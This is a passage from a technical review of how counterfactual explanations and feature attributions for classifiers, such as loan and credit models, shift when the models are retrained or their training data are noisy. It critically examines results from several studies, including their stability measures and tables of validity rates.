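Label noise also increases the number of models that retraining could produce. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on correct labels, their expected accuracies differ by only (1 − 2r)(a₁ − a₂) when a share r of the labels is flipped. With a tenth of the labels flipped, a model that was 0.6 points behind the best is 0.48 points behind, so it enters a Rashomon set that includes every model within half a point of the best.

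Semenova and colleagues describe how noise can lead to large Rashomon sets through the analyst's own decisions. Noise raises the variance of a model's loss, which widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The analyst notices the gap and switches to simpler models, and in a simpler class a larger fraction of the models are close to the best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noisy data allow models of widely differing complexity to belong to the same Rashomon set. A bank might then replace a neural network with a small decision tree and lose almost no accuracy, although the two can have very differently shaped decision boundaries.

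The set tends to grow even if the analyst changes nothing. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, drew 25 noisy versions at each level, and counted all the sparse decision trees of depth 4 within the margin. On average the number of trees rose with the noise. They also measured how much the predictions in the set differed, by averaging the disagreement over all pairs of distinct prediction patterns. This average rose for most data sets but stayed about the same for two, one of them the FICO credit data, probably because those were already noisy. They prove an upper limit for it, which is

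$$2(L+\theta)\big(1-(L+\theta)\big) + 2\theta$$

where L is the error rate of the best model on the data and θ is the margin. For L = 10% and a margin of half a point the limit is 19.8%, and for L = 15% it is 27.2%.

A rising upper limit on disagreement does not prove that disagreement rises, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower limit and that most of their support is experimental. However, they do prove that for ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, noise in the features increases the fraction of models that count as good. It is also uncertain whether having more good models makes explanations less stable. In the networks that Apicella and colleagues trained, larger Rashomon sets did not always go with lower agreement between feature attributions.

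### A coin flip on the boundary

The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or just past it, so the old advice fails when retraining moves the boundary away from the applicant but still works when the boundary moves towards her. If the two directions are equally likely, the advice fails about half the time, however small the movement.

Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, arrive at the same figure from a different starting point. In their set-up the model stays fixed and the person carries out the advice inexactly, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ in each feature. For a linear model with score f, the probability that the counterfactual x′ fails is

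$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A counterfactual exactly on the boundary has a score of 0, and Φ(0) is one half. Since f(x′)/‖w‖ is the distance past the boundary, the same formula holds if the person is exact and the boundary moves by a normally distributed amount. It also gives the size of the safety margin an applicant would need. If an income threshold of £45,000 shifts with a standard deviation of £1,000, advice to earn £45,000 fails half the time, and advice to earn £46,645 fails 5% of the time.

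The figure of one half is an average over many possible retrainings. In a single retraining, a threshold moves the same way for everyone who relies on it, which is why every piece of income advice failed at once in the two-route model. If the bank retrains because more borrowers have started to default, the boundary will probably move away from most applicants, and the failure rate could be close to 100%. A counterfactual at a corner is also more likely to fail, because it depends on two thresholds. Our applicant's nearest counterfactual under the model that required both a high income and a low debt, (2, 2.1), was at such a corner. If the two thresholds move independently, there is only a one in four chance that both stay where they are or move in her favour, as they must for the counterfactual to remain valid.

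A more precise search for the nearest counterfactual makes the result more fragile. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) reports an experiment in which changing the features by between one millionth and one hundredth was enough to undo the recommended action that required the least effort. The advice for linear classifiers was especially fragile because a computer can accurately find the true least-effort action for these models.

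The obvious remedy is to recommend a point further away. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju prove that if the shifts in the model average out to zero, the more distant of two counterfactuals for the same applicant is, on average, no more likely to fail. They also estimate that when a straight boundary moves outwards by a distance δ, a recommendation fails with probability 1 − e^(−ρδ), assuming that the search overshoots the original boundary by an exponentially distributed amount with rate ρ. If the average overshoot is worth £1,000 of income and the boundary moves by £500, 39% of the recommendations fail.

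The proof assumes that a point further from the applicant is also further inside the approved region. This is true for a single straight boundary, but the boundaries of deep neural networks have many pieces. Suppose a network approves applicants only if some feature is between 2 and 3. For an applicant at 0, the nearest counterfactual is 2. A recommendation of 2.5 is safer, but 2.9 is within 0.1 of the upper boundary and so is nearly as fragile as 2, despite being further from the applicant. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer. Under mild conditions on two of its boundaries, for any starting point there is another point at least as far from the first boundary that lies exactly on the second. They also show that distance is guaranteed to be a reliable guide only in linear models. In their experiments, a counterfactual's distance from the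 starting point accounted for about 5% of the variation in failure rates in all comparisons but one.

Black and colleagues recommend looking instead for points where the network's confidence is high and its output changes slowly nearby. When the score is flat and well above the threshold, neither a small error nor a small step will bring the point back to a refusal. A flat score is a problem near the threshold, as noted earlier, because a small error can then move the boundary a long way. The theorem they offer in support applies only when retraining changes nothing but the network's top layer.

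Models that combine many decision trees have no slope to examine, because their scores change in steps. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* that a point with a very high score can lie right next to points with low ones. They therefore judge a counterfactual by the average score of points sampled around it, minus the standard deviation of those scores.

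### Categories and random starts

Features with only a few possible values also cause jumps, and some small changes in the model then have no effect at all. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) considers a model with one yes-or-no feature, coded as 1 or 0, which approves people above a threshold between the two. The only possible advice is to change "no" to "yes", and it remains valid as long as the threshold stays below 1. Once the threshold reaches 1, the advice fails for everyone. If the feature has several categories and the method picks at random among the approved ones, the failure rate is the share of those categories that the new model refuses. For example, if the old model approved five categories and the new model refuses one of them, the failure rate is 20%.

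A small change in the model can also make a categorical feature insufficient to reverse a decision. Suppose a loan applicant's score is 0.30 too low and having a guarantor would add 0.32. The explanation is that she would have got the loan with a guarantor. If retraining leaves her 0.33 short, a guarantor is no longer enough. She either has a guarantor or doesn't, so the new explanation has to add a second change or drop the guarantor. If the explanation had used income alone, the recommended increase would have grown by a tenth.

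In the two-route model, a search with a random start, like the one in Christodoulou and Sun's noise experiment, may stop on the debt route even when the income route is slightly shorter, because every small step from there makes the result worse. If the search ends on the income route 60% of the time and on the debt route 40% of the time, two runs on the same model give different explanations 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

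## An experiment that lowers accuracy by adding noise

The shape of the decision boundary shows how an explanation can jump, but not how far explanations typically move when noise makes a model less accurate. To measure this, Christodoulou and Sun added noise to data sets in steps, retrained several classifiers at each step, and compared each person's new counterfactual with the one from the cleanest version of the data. They report large changes, which they call disproportionate to the loss of accuracy. It is less clear that the loss of accuracy, or even the change in the model, caused these changes.

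### Data, classifiers and search methods

Christodoulou and Sun generated four synthetic data sets of increasing complexity. The first has two features that help predict the outcome, and the second has ten. They also used three real data sets. German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. Adult Income comes from 1994 US Census Bureau data, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used about 10,000 people from it. Give Me Some Credit covers about 120,000 borrowers, of whom they used a tenth. The task is to predict who will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years.

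To make a noisier version of a data set, they added normally distributed errors to the features and flipped some of the labels at random. They chose the amounts of noise so that accuracy fell by roughly the same amount from one level to the next. On each version, they trained a logistic regression (a linear model whose score is a probability), a Bayesian logistic regression (which keeps a range of plausible weights), a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network.

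The counterfactuals came from four methods. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solves linear problems exactly, even when some quantities must be whole numbers, so it finds the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier without random search. NICE builds a counterfactual from the nearest real case in the data that got the desired outcome. RL uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a second model that proposes counterfactuals. DiCE is an open-source library that produces sets of differing counterfactuals. Not every method works with every classifier, and the study covers 11 pairings.

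Christodoulou and Sun left a pairing out of their graphs if more than 10% of its counterfactuals were missing or wrong, which removed DiCE from all the graphs for Give Me Some Credit. The graphs therefore cover only pairings that mostly worked. If an applicant gets a counterfactual from the old model and none from the new one, the explanation is surely unstable, but the change can't be measured as a distance because there is no second counterfactual.

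### Measuring how far an explanation moved

The study's main measure is a relative distance. For a new counterfactual a and the baseline counterfactual b from the cleanest data, it is

$$D_{rel}(a, b) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,|a_j - b_j|}{\sum_j w_j\,|b_j|}$$

The weight w_j of a numerical feature is 1/MAD_j, where MAD_j is the feature's median absolute deviation, as in the distance Wachter and colleagues proposed. For a category coded as 1 or 0, the weight is 1/(0.674 σ_j), where σ_j is the standard deviation. The factor 0.674 puts both kinds of feature on a common scale, because the MAD of a normal distribution is 0.674 times its standard deviation.

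The figures are hard to interpret because the denominator is the baseline counterfactual's distance from zero, not the size of the change it recommends. The loan applicant's first counterfactual was an income of £45,000 with a debt of £12,000. With the spreads assumed earlier (£10,000 and £4,000), its distance from zero is 4.5 + 3 = 7.5. Her second was an income of £30,000 with a debt of £6,000, which differs from the first by 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The relative distance is only 3/7.5 = 0.40, although the advice has changed completely.

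Suppose the bank's form also records her age, 40, with a spread of ten years. Age adds 4 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the relative distance falls to 0.26. Now suppose the bank uses only income and debt, but records them as differences from their averages, say £35,000 and £10,000, as developers often do before training. The first counterfactual then has a size of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the relative distance rises to 2.0. The relative distance between the same two pieces of advice can therefore be 0.26, 0.40 or 2.0. Christodoulou and Sun introduced the denominator to compare data sets with different numbers of features, but such comparisons depend on where each feature's zero is set.

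Within one data set the measure is more useful, because the baseline stays the same.

### What moved and what stayed put

The table gives the median relative distance in the first and fourth synthetic data sets at three levels of noise.

| Classifier and method | Set 1, low | Set 1, medium | Set 1, high | Set 4, low | Set 4, medium | Set 4, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MILP | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
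| Logistic regression, NICE | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| Logistic regression, DiCE | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Random forest, NICE | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 1.01 | 1.23 |
| Neural network, NICE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| Neural network, DiCE | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

The third and fourth data sets have more features. Christodoulou and Sun found that as accuracy fell by 25%, the distance doubled in the third and tripled in the fourth. It levelled off once accuracy was down to about 0.7. Some levelling off is expected, because the distance stops growing once the two counterfactuals are unrelated. If features are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, two unrelated points have a relative distance of about 1.41. If the fourth data set is roughly like that, its medians of about 1.2 at high noise mean that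 the new counterfactuals had little relation to the old ones.

In the simplest data set the explanations stayed closer to their starting points, and with MILP they were further away at medium noise than at high noise. (The appendix table for the second data set repeats all 132 figures from the first and does not fit the separate table of differences for the second, so it is presumably a copying error and no evidence about a second data set.)

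One example from the Adult data is the random forest with NICE, where the median change rose from 36 to 46 while accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Another is a married 28-year-old man, a high-school graduate who worked 40 hours a week. He earned more than $50,000, but the model predicted that he did not. At four increasing levels of noise, DiCE applied to logistic regression changed his age to 25, 25, 61 and 19 to get the other prediction, along with several other changes each time.

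The borrower in the question about a 0.5 drop in accuracy comes from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Christodoulou and Sun plot two of this person's ten features, the share of available credit in use and monthly debt payments as a share of income. Over the first four noise levels, the counterfactual moves away from the borrower's actual position and then back, and it is closest at the highest of the four. They point out that the other eight features were changing too. The full counterfactual can therefore still be far from where it began even when its path returns on a two-dimensional plot.

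Christodoulou and Sun report less volatility on the Adult data, where they were somewhat surprised to find that the medians held steady as noise increased. They judged DiCE and NICE the most reliable methods there. But in their appendix table, the median for logistic regression with DiCE rises from 0.68 at low noise to 1.40 at high noise, and the median for the random forest with NICE rises from 0.66 to 1.57. These medians are also hard to reconcile with the 36 and 46 they quote for the forest, whether or not those two numbers are percentages.

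MILP moved in the opposite direction on two of the real data sets, where its explanations came closer to their baselines as noise increased. Its median distance for logistic regression fell from 7.68 to 4.80 on Adult between low and high noise, and from 20.98 to 7.10 on German Credit between low and medium noise. A distance of 21 times the baseline's size may reflect a baseline close to zero more than a drastic change in advice.

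They also tested lack of knowledge, using the third synthetic data set. In one version they added errors that were not normally distributed, and in another they withheld some of the numerical features. Neither changed the distances much more than ordinary noise had, and for neural networks the difference was close to zero. But they added noise step by step to each altered version. If each version also had its own baseline, the test shows that explanations from an incomplete model are no more sensitive to noise, but not that an applicant would get the same explanation once the bank added the missing question to its form.

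No pairing of classifier and explanation method was always the most stable, and the more accurate classifier did not always have the more stable explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest was more accurate than the neural network at high noise, but its explanations were less stable with NICE, with a median distance of 10.54 against the network's 8.28. In most comparisons, stability differed little between people the model had rightly refused and those it had wrongly refused.

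### Is the change out of proportion?

Christodoulou and Sun put the rise from 36 to 46 at about 22% and compare it with a fall in accuracy of about 4%. The rise is 28%, since 10 is 28% of 36 and 22% of 46, and this correction helps their case. A more serious problem is that the size of the fall depends on whether they measure accuracy or error. When accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.80, the error rate rises from 0.17 to 0.20, which is an increase of 18%, and the data give no reason to prefer either measure.

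In the third and fourth synthetic data sets, the disproportion disappears if we measure the change in error rate instead of accuracy. Accuracy falls by 25% to 0.70, so it must have started at about 0.93. The error rate therefore rises from about 7% to 30%, more than four times its original value, while the distances double or triple.

The two quantities are also mismatched, because accuracy falls from a high value while distance from the baseline starts at zero. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy and each percentage point lost moves the typical counterfactual by 0.1. When accuracy fell from 89% to 88%, a drop of about 1%, the distance would double from 0.1 to 0.2, even though it is exactly proportional to the accuracy lost.

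A fairer comparison is between the distance and the accuracy lost since the baseline. On the Adult data, a 28% rise in distance is faster than the growth in lost accuracy only if the cleanest model had an accuracy of about 0.94 or more, well above what standard models reach on those data. So by this comparison the distance grew more slowly than the loss, which means most of the movement had already happened by the time accuracy fell to 0.83.

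This suggests a better argument for their conclusion than the one they give. An applicant would worry about a large change in the explanation at the first slight loss of accuracy, whatever happens afterwards. A fall of 25% doesn't show whether that happens, since it is more than 40 times as large as a drop of half a percentage point. The low-noise results are more relevant, but interpreting them first requires knowing how much the explanations would have changed if the model had stayed the same.

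### What the random search contributes

DiCE's gradient-based method follows the slope of the model's score towards a nearby counterfactual. It did not work in the software that Christodoulou and Sun used, so they ran DiCE with random search and wrote that such technical issues do not affect their conclusions. According to the introductory guide to DiCE, the gradient method applies only to differentiable models such as neural networks, so for the random forests they would have needed random search or one of the library's two other sampling methods anyway.

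In DiCE's source code, the random search makes 1,000 copies of the applicant's record and, for every feature, draws 1,000 values from anywhere in that feature's permitted range. In each copy it replaces one randomly chosen feature with a drawn value and keeps the copies that get the desired outcome. It then changes another randomly chosen feature in each copy and tests them again. After at least two such rounds, it stops as soon as it has enough successful copies. If it has more than the user asked for, it picks among them at random, not by distance from the applicant. Finally, it tries to undo some of the changes to numerical features.

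The result may be far from the nearest counterfactual. The DiCE library's tutorial, *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, also uses the Adult data. It trains one random forest and explains its prediction for a 27-year-old man. The random search first proposes two counterfactuals, aged 39 and 85. With the same model but a different random seed, it proposes four, aged 87, 67, 61 and 72. The library's two other sampling methods propose only ages between 25 and 28 for the same man and model. One uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly improves a population of candidates, and the other looks up the closest real cases in the data.

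Given that, suggested ages of 25, 25, 61 and 19 are weak evidence that noise changed the model. The other details of the Adult example also look like products of the search. Each counterfactual changes seven to nine of the man's 11 features. Two describe a husband who has never married, and three lower his education, which is unlikely to have helped raise his predicted income. But all four raise his capital gains from nothing to at least $40,640, and that change alone may well have been enough to reverse the prediction. If so, the four explanations share the change that mattered and differ in changes that the search happened to leave in.

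The results include no second run at unchanged noise, which would have shown how much of the movement comes from the search. The low-noise results for the first synthetic data set are close to such a run. With MILP, at least 90% of people had a relative distance of 0.00 to two decimal places, as did at least 90% with NICE on both logistic regression and the random forest, so the models can hardly have changed. Yet DiCE's median distance was already 0.82 for both of these classifiers and 0.94 for the neural network. At high noise its medians were 1.05, 1.25 and 1.06, so between two thirds and nine tenths of the high-noise distance was already present at low noise.

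Fixing the seed would not have solved the problem. The permitted range of each feature comes from the training data unless the user sets it, so new data can turn the same random numbers into different values. Even with identical candidates, the final random pick depends on how many of them succeed. If one more succeeds after the model is retrained, the pick may be a completely different person.

But random search cannot explain everything in the table. MILP doesn't use random search, and its median in the fourth data set still rose from 0.22 at low noise to 1.19 at high noise, almost as high as DiCE's. At low noise in that data set, DiCE's median was 0.40, so the search may have added about 0.2 to the movement seen with MILP. The search seems to account for almost all of the movement with two features and a modest share in the more complex data. A natural explanation for the rest is that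 the boundary moves, since label noise flattens a model's scores and so lets the boundary shift further between retrainings.

### Noise in the test cases

Noise in the test cases is another possible source of movement, and it affects MILP too. Christodoulou and Sun describe adding noise to a copy of the whole data set before dividing it into training and test cases, so the test cases also had noisy labels and features.

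Noisy test labels lower measured accuracy even when a model's decisions stay the same, as the label-flip calculation showed, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from the labels rather than from a change in the model. If anything, this strengthens the case against the explanations, because they changed a lot while the model changed less than the drop in accuracy suggests.

Adding noise to the test features, by contrast, changes the input rather than the model. If the study explained the altered records, it was explaining the decision about a slightly different person at each level, and the counterfactual would have changed even if the model had not. The order of the steps suggests that it did explain the altered records, although the Adult example shows all four counterfactuals next to a single original record.

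The instability test by Artelt and colleagues, which alters a person's details while keeping the model fixed, gives an idea of the size of this effect. They used errors of variance 1 and added up how far the nearest counterfactual moved across all features. For softmax regression, a linear classifier that can handle several classes, the median was 10.16 on wine data with 13 features, 24.04 on breast-cancer data with 30 features and 53.71 on handwritten digits with 64 features. An error of variance 1 has an average size of about 0.80, so the test cases themselves moved by about 10.4, 23.9 and 51.1, which is about as far as their nearest counterfactuals moved.

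Artelt and colleagues got similar figures with decision trees (9.25, 24.05 and 56.56), so the effect was not limited to linear models. For MILP in the fourth synthetic data set, some unknown part of the rise from 0.22 to 1.19 could therefore come directly from noise in the records. A bank does not add noise to an applicant's details when it retrains its model, so that part of the rise would not help her know what to expect.

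The significance tests cannot separate these causes. For each pairing, Christodoulou and Sun compared the distances person by person with those of the most stable pairing at the same noise level, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences. They also used a Bayesian model to estimate the probability that the pairing that appeared more stable truly was. Most of the differences were highly significant, and most of the probabilities were close to 1. These results support the claim that the methods differ on these data, which is expected when one method picks its answers at random and another solves for the nearest point.

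The tests also treat each person as independent evidence, although everyone at a given noise level received an explanation from the same retrained model. A chance shift in that model's decision boundary changes hundreds of explanations at once. The study describes only one noisy copy of the data per noise level, so a pairing's position at that level could depend heavily on chance. Even with the records and the search held fixed, measuring the model's effect would require retraining it many times at the same noise level.

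## Experiments in which models are retrained and accuracy hardly moves

Retraining a model many times on almost unchanged data shows how much an explanation depends on chance differences in training. For each data set, Black and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network, generated counterfactuals from it, and then trained 200 more networks. Half differed from the original only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The other half had the same starting weights, but one record was missing from their training data. They then counted how many of the original counterfactuals failed to get the desired outcome from the new networks. This measured whether the counterfactuals stayed valid, whereas Christodoulou and Sun measured how far each new explanation was from the old one.

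Three of their six data sets concern credit: the records of 30,000 Taiwanese borrowers, German Credit, and HELOC, which covers about 10,000 American homeowners who applied for credit secured on their homes. The Seizure data are brain recordings. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that failed, first when one record was removed and then when the seed was changed.

| How the method chooses a counterfactual | German Credit | HELOC | Taiwanese Credit | Seizure |
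|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of changes | 41 / 56 | 30 / 43 | 30 / 78 | – |
| Smallest straight-line distance | 36 / 56 | 55 / 61 | 27 / 72 | 64 / 77 |
| Search radius that widens until it finds one | 28 / 61 | 4 / 11 | 4 / 24 | 94 / 94 |
| Short distance, with a pull towards real records | 25 / 40 | 25 / 34 | 29 / 53 | 48 / 54 |
| Random search among realistic records | 20 / 35 | 5 / 15 | 2 / 20 | 16 / 11 |
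| Smallest straight-line distance, then Stable Neighbor Search | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 13 |

On the brain recordings, 94% of the counterfactuals from the widening search failed after either change. On the Taiwanese data, removing one of 22,500 training records invalidated 27% to 30% of the counterfactuals from the two methods that minimise distance. This may be more surprising, since one borrower can hardly alter the overall pattern. But a network learns in batches, and the missing record probably changed the make-up of later batches too, so small differences could build up during training. A bank that deletes one customer's file and retrains could therefore invalidate its advice to many others.

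Black and colleagues' own method, Stable Neighbor Search, moves a counterfactual to a nearby point where the network is more confident. It removed most of the failures, but on HELOC it raised the average straight-line distance to the counterfactual from 0.11 to 1.71. The random search among realistic records also has low failure rates in the table, but these rates cover only people for whom a method found a counterfactual. On the Taiwanese data, this search found one for only 14% of people.

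Black and colleagues do not report how accurate their networks were. Removing one record in 22,500 can hardly have changed their accuracy, but the effect of a new random seed is less obvious.

### Eight kinds of change

Kostrzewa and Zięba published a broader comparison in September 2026, testing eight methods against the same changed models. Earlier researchers had each tested their own method against changed models they chose themselves, so nobody could compare the published scores. Kostrzewa and Zięba used data on breast cancer, diabetes and wine quality as well as HELOC, and trained five networks on each data set from different random starts. They then made 25 changed versions of each network for each of eight kinds of change, or 1,000 per data set. They used each method to explain up to 250 unfavourable decisions by each original network.

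Retraining on a resampled version of the training data changed 4.9% of test predictions on average, a different network architecture changed 4.7%, and a new random start changed 4.6%. Flipping between 1% and 10% of the training labels changed 3.7%, and different training settings changed 3.1%. Adding new records changed 2.2%, and deleting up to a tenth of the old ones changed 1.9%. Small random shifts in the parameters of the finished network changed just under 1%.

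These percentages also limit how far accuracy can have moved, because two models' accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of cases on which the models disagree, and they usually differ by much less. Kostrzewa and Zięba do not tabulate the accuracy of the changed models, but they give it for the five original networks, which differ only in their random start. On HELOC, these networks had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) between 72.7% and 73.5%. A new random start therefore typically moves accuracy on HELOC by about half a point, which is the size of the change in the question about the loan applicant.

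The label flips can be compared with the noise experiment. Mislabelling up to a tenth of the training records changed fewer predictions than restarting the training from different random weights. But mislabelling moved the networks' scores more, by an average of 0.045 compared with 0.036 for restarting, as expected if label noise pulls scores towards the middle. So when an experiment both adds noise and restarts the training, much of the change in decisions could come from the restart.

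The next table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that remained valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change. The last column is the average change per feature on HELOC, in units of that feature's typical spread.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC | Distance on HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter-style search | 67.8 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 52.1 | 0.435 |
| Nearest real case | 94.8 | 85.9 | 82.0 | 83.1 | 0.858 |
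| RBR | 77.1 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 66.8 | 0.487 |
| ROAR-LIME | 94.9 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.477 |
| APΔS | 58.5 | 83.5 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0 | 99.3 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 0.948 |
| RobX | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.959 |

The first two methods do not account for stability, while the other six were designed for it. The Wachter-style search minimises distance much as Wachter and colleagues proposed. Only 52% to 68% of its counterfactuals survived, although each kind of change altered fewer than 5% of test predictions on average. These counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, unlike most test cases.

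The averages conceal large differences between kinds of change. On breast cancer, 96% of the Wachter-style counterfactuals survived the small parameter shifts, but only half survived a new random start. The survival rate of APΔS, the method mentioned earlier, fell from 94% to 11% on the same data, and was 16% with a new architecture. APΔS guarantees validity only for parameter changes up to the size of those in a short update of the existing network, so its low survival rate after full retraining does not contradict the guarantee. But a lender cannot rely on such a guarantee without knowing how the next model will be produced.

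Counterfactuals from BetaRCE, RNCE and RobX survived every kind of change at average rates of 97% to 100%, but they usually required the person to change more. On HELOC, the Wachter-style search changed each of the 20 features by an average of 0.435 of its typical spread, compared with 0.959 for RobX. Summed over the features, as in the distance that Wachter and colleagues defined, the totals are 8.7 and 19.2. An applicant who wants advice that survives retraining may therefore have to change more than twice as much. A stricter setting of RobX raised the average change per feature to 1.367 without improving survival, because every counterfactual from the ordinary setting had already survived.

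A longer distance does not guarantee stability, though. Counterfactuals that used the nearest real case with a good outcome were almost as far away as BetaRCE's (0.858 against 0.920), yet 17% of them failed, compared with 2% for BetaRCE. Stability does not always require a longer distance, either. On HELOC, APΔS's counterfactuals were closer to the applicant than those of the Wachter-style search, and almost 95% of them survived. They were also closer and more stable on diabetes and wine quality. The Wachter-style search was therefore not finding the nearest counterfactuals, and some of its failures could have been avoided without increasing the distance.

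The results probably differ between data sets because of how APΔS estimates the size of a typical update. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how far a short update moved the parameters and set the method to guard against shifts of that size. The largest shift was about 0.05 on HELOC but less than 0.008 on breast cancer, where the pool of new records was much smaller, so the method guarded against changes about six times as large on HELOC.

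The survival rates count only counterfactuals that worked for the original model. This inflates the rate for ROAR-LIME, which proposed a counterfactual for every case in the wine-quality data, but only 73% of them produced the desired outcome in the original model. Counting the rest as failures lowers its survival rate from 93% to 68%, below the 82% achieved by using the nearest real case as the counterfactual, a method that doesn't consider stability.

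Like Black and colleagues, Kostrzewa and Zięba measured whether explanations remained valid, not whether they stayed the same. The 52% and 68% are therefore better evidence about whether the advice still holds than about whether a reader would notice that the explanation had changed.

### Feature attributions vary as well

Researchers have also compared feature attributions between equally accurate models, measuring directly how similar the attributions were. These comparisons can help show whether volatility is specific to counterfactuals, which depend on the exact position of the decision boundary.

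Apicella and colleagues looked for the source of the variation. Training a network typically uses random numbers in at least three places: the starting weights, the order of the training records, and dropout, which temporarily switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. They varied one of these at a time, kept the other two fixed, and trained 100 networks for each setting. They compared which features had the highest scores in pairs of networks that gave the same prediction for the same case. They repeated this with four attribution methods, and for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features.

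On three tabular data sets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms), networks that differed in their starting weights generally shared fewer of their top features than networks that differed only in the order of the records or in dropout. Varying all three sources together gave results much like varying the starting weights alone. On two sets of images, the effects of the three sources differed less. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely for images because the top tenth of a colour picture contains about 307 values. But two random choices of a tenth of the features share a tenth of their members on average, however many features there are. The experiment also used a different type of network for the images, so it cannot show what caused the difference.

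In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured how much similar models agree about real driving scenes. Each model predicted what a car would do, such as steer left slowly, and a feature attribution then ranked about 40 features of the object that had caused the action. One group had 100 models made of decision trees, all performing within 2% of each other. The other had 32 graph neural networks, which process a whole scene as a network of related objects, all performing within 5% of the best.

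They summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The tree models scored 0.32 on average and the neural networks 0.07. W is easier to interpret as an average rank correlation between two models. For m models this is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

which gives 0.31 for the tree models and 0.04 for the neural networks. Knowing how one of these neural networks ranked the features would thus be almost no help in guessing how another did.

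A ranking of 40 features may exaggerate the problem, since many of them probably have scores near zero and their order means little. When Spieker and colleagues compared only which features ranked among the most important few, the tree models agreed well, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The neural networks agreed on the top feature but increasingly disagreed about the features below it. Agreement was also higher among tree models that had identified the correct object, where W rose to 0.40. A loan applicant who hears only the one or two main reasons for a refusal would notice less change than an auditor who reads the whole list.

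### Two explanations or a continuous range

Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, argues that when retraining changes an explanation, the possible explanations fall into a few distinct types rather than a continuous range. For both breast-cancer data and the COMPAS records of defendants, she made ten splits into training and test data and trained 1,000 logistic regressions for each split. For each model she averaged the size of every feature's attribution over the test cases, then used a clustering algorithm to group the models by these averages. The algorithm found two well-separated groups every time. Within each split, the two groups had practically the same accuracy, for example 96.2% for both in one of the breast-cancer splits.

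Bensmail varied the regularisation strength, the size of the penalty on large weights, from 0.01 to 100. When she fixed it at 1, all the explanations fell into a single group. The variation did not come from chance in training, because the logistic regression she used has exactly one solution when the data and settings are fixed. The result is still relevant, since a bank may well choose a new strength when it retrains, but that bank would be changing a setting, not just repeating the same procedure.

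The groups also may not be distinct. Before clustering, Bensmail's method subtracts the average explanation from each explanation and rescales the result to length 1. Suppose the explanations were spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. Subtracting their average, 5, leaves values from −5 to 5, and rescaling turns every negative value into −1 and every positive value into 1, so the even spread becomes two separate groups. Her plots show the breast-cancer explanations along a smooth arc, which is the kind of shape this procedure would split in two.

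A related objection is that the groups are simply models with weak and strong regularisation. Bensmail replies that both groups contain strengths from the whole range. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. The solution changes gradually with the strength, so models with nearly equal strengths should have nearly equal explanations. Within each group, the mean and standard deviation of the strengths are close to those of a random draw from the whole range on a logarithmic scale (10.9 and 20.6). The table may pair the strengths with the wrong runs. She also found two regions for random forests, which do involve chance, but there she varied settings such as the depth of the trees at the same time. Her results are good evidence that equally accurate models can have quite different explanations, but weak evidence that the explanations come in separate types.

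The choice of regularisation also affected individual decisions. In one split of the breast-cancer data, a model from one group gave a malignant tumour a 72% chance of being malignant and a model from the other gave it 4%, although both were about 95% accurate. That difference would matter more to the patient than the change in the explanation.

### What the explanation method contributes

Explanations sometimes change little when models are retrained. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models of six types to predict California house prices and another 85 to predict wine quality. They kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. When they compared pairs of these models using the attribution method SHAP, the top feature differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. With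 LIME, another common method, the top feature differed in 3% of comparisons for houses and less than 1% for wine.

SHAP and LIME explained the same models, so differences between the models can't account for the gap between the two methods. LIME fits a simple linear model around each case and may pick out the same dominant feature even where the underlying models differ. SHAP's disagreements may not reflect real differences between the models. If two models rely on different features, each should react more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. This was true in only 24% of the disagreements for houses and 34% for wine, about the same as for random attributions. SHAP therefore seems to produce much of the apparent volatility on these data, and LIME may produce much of the apparent stability.

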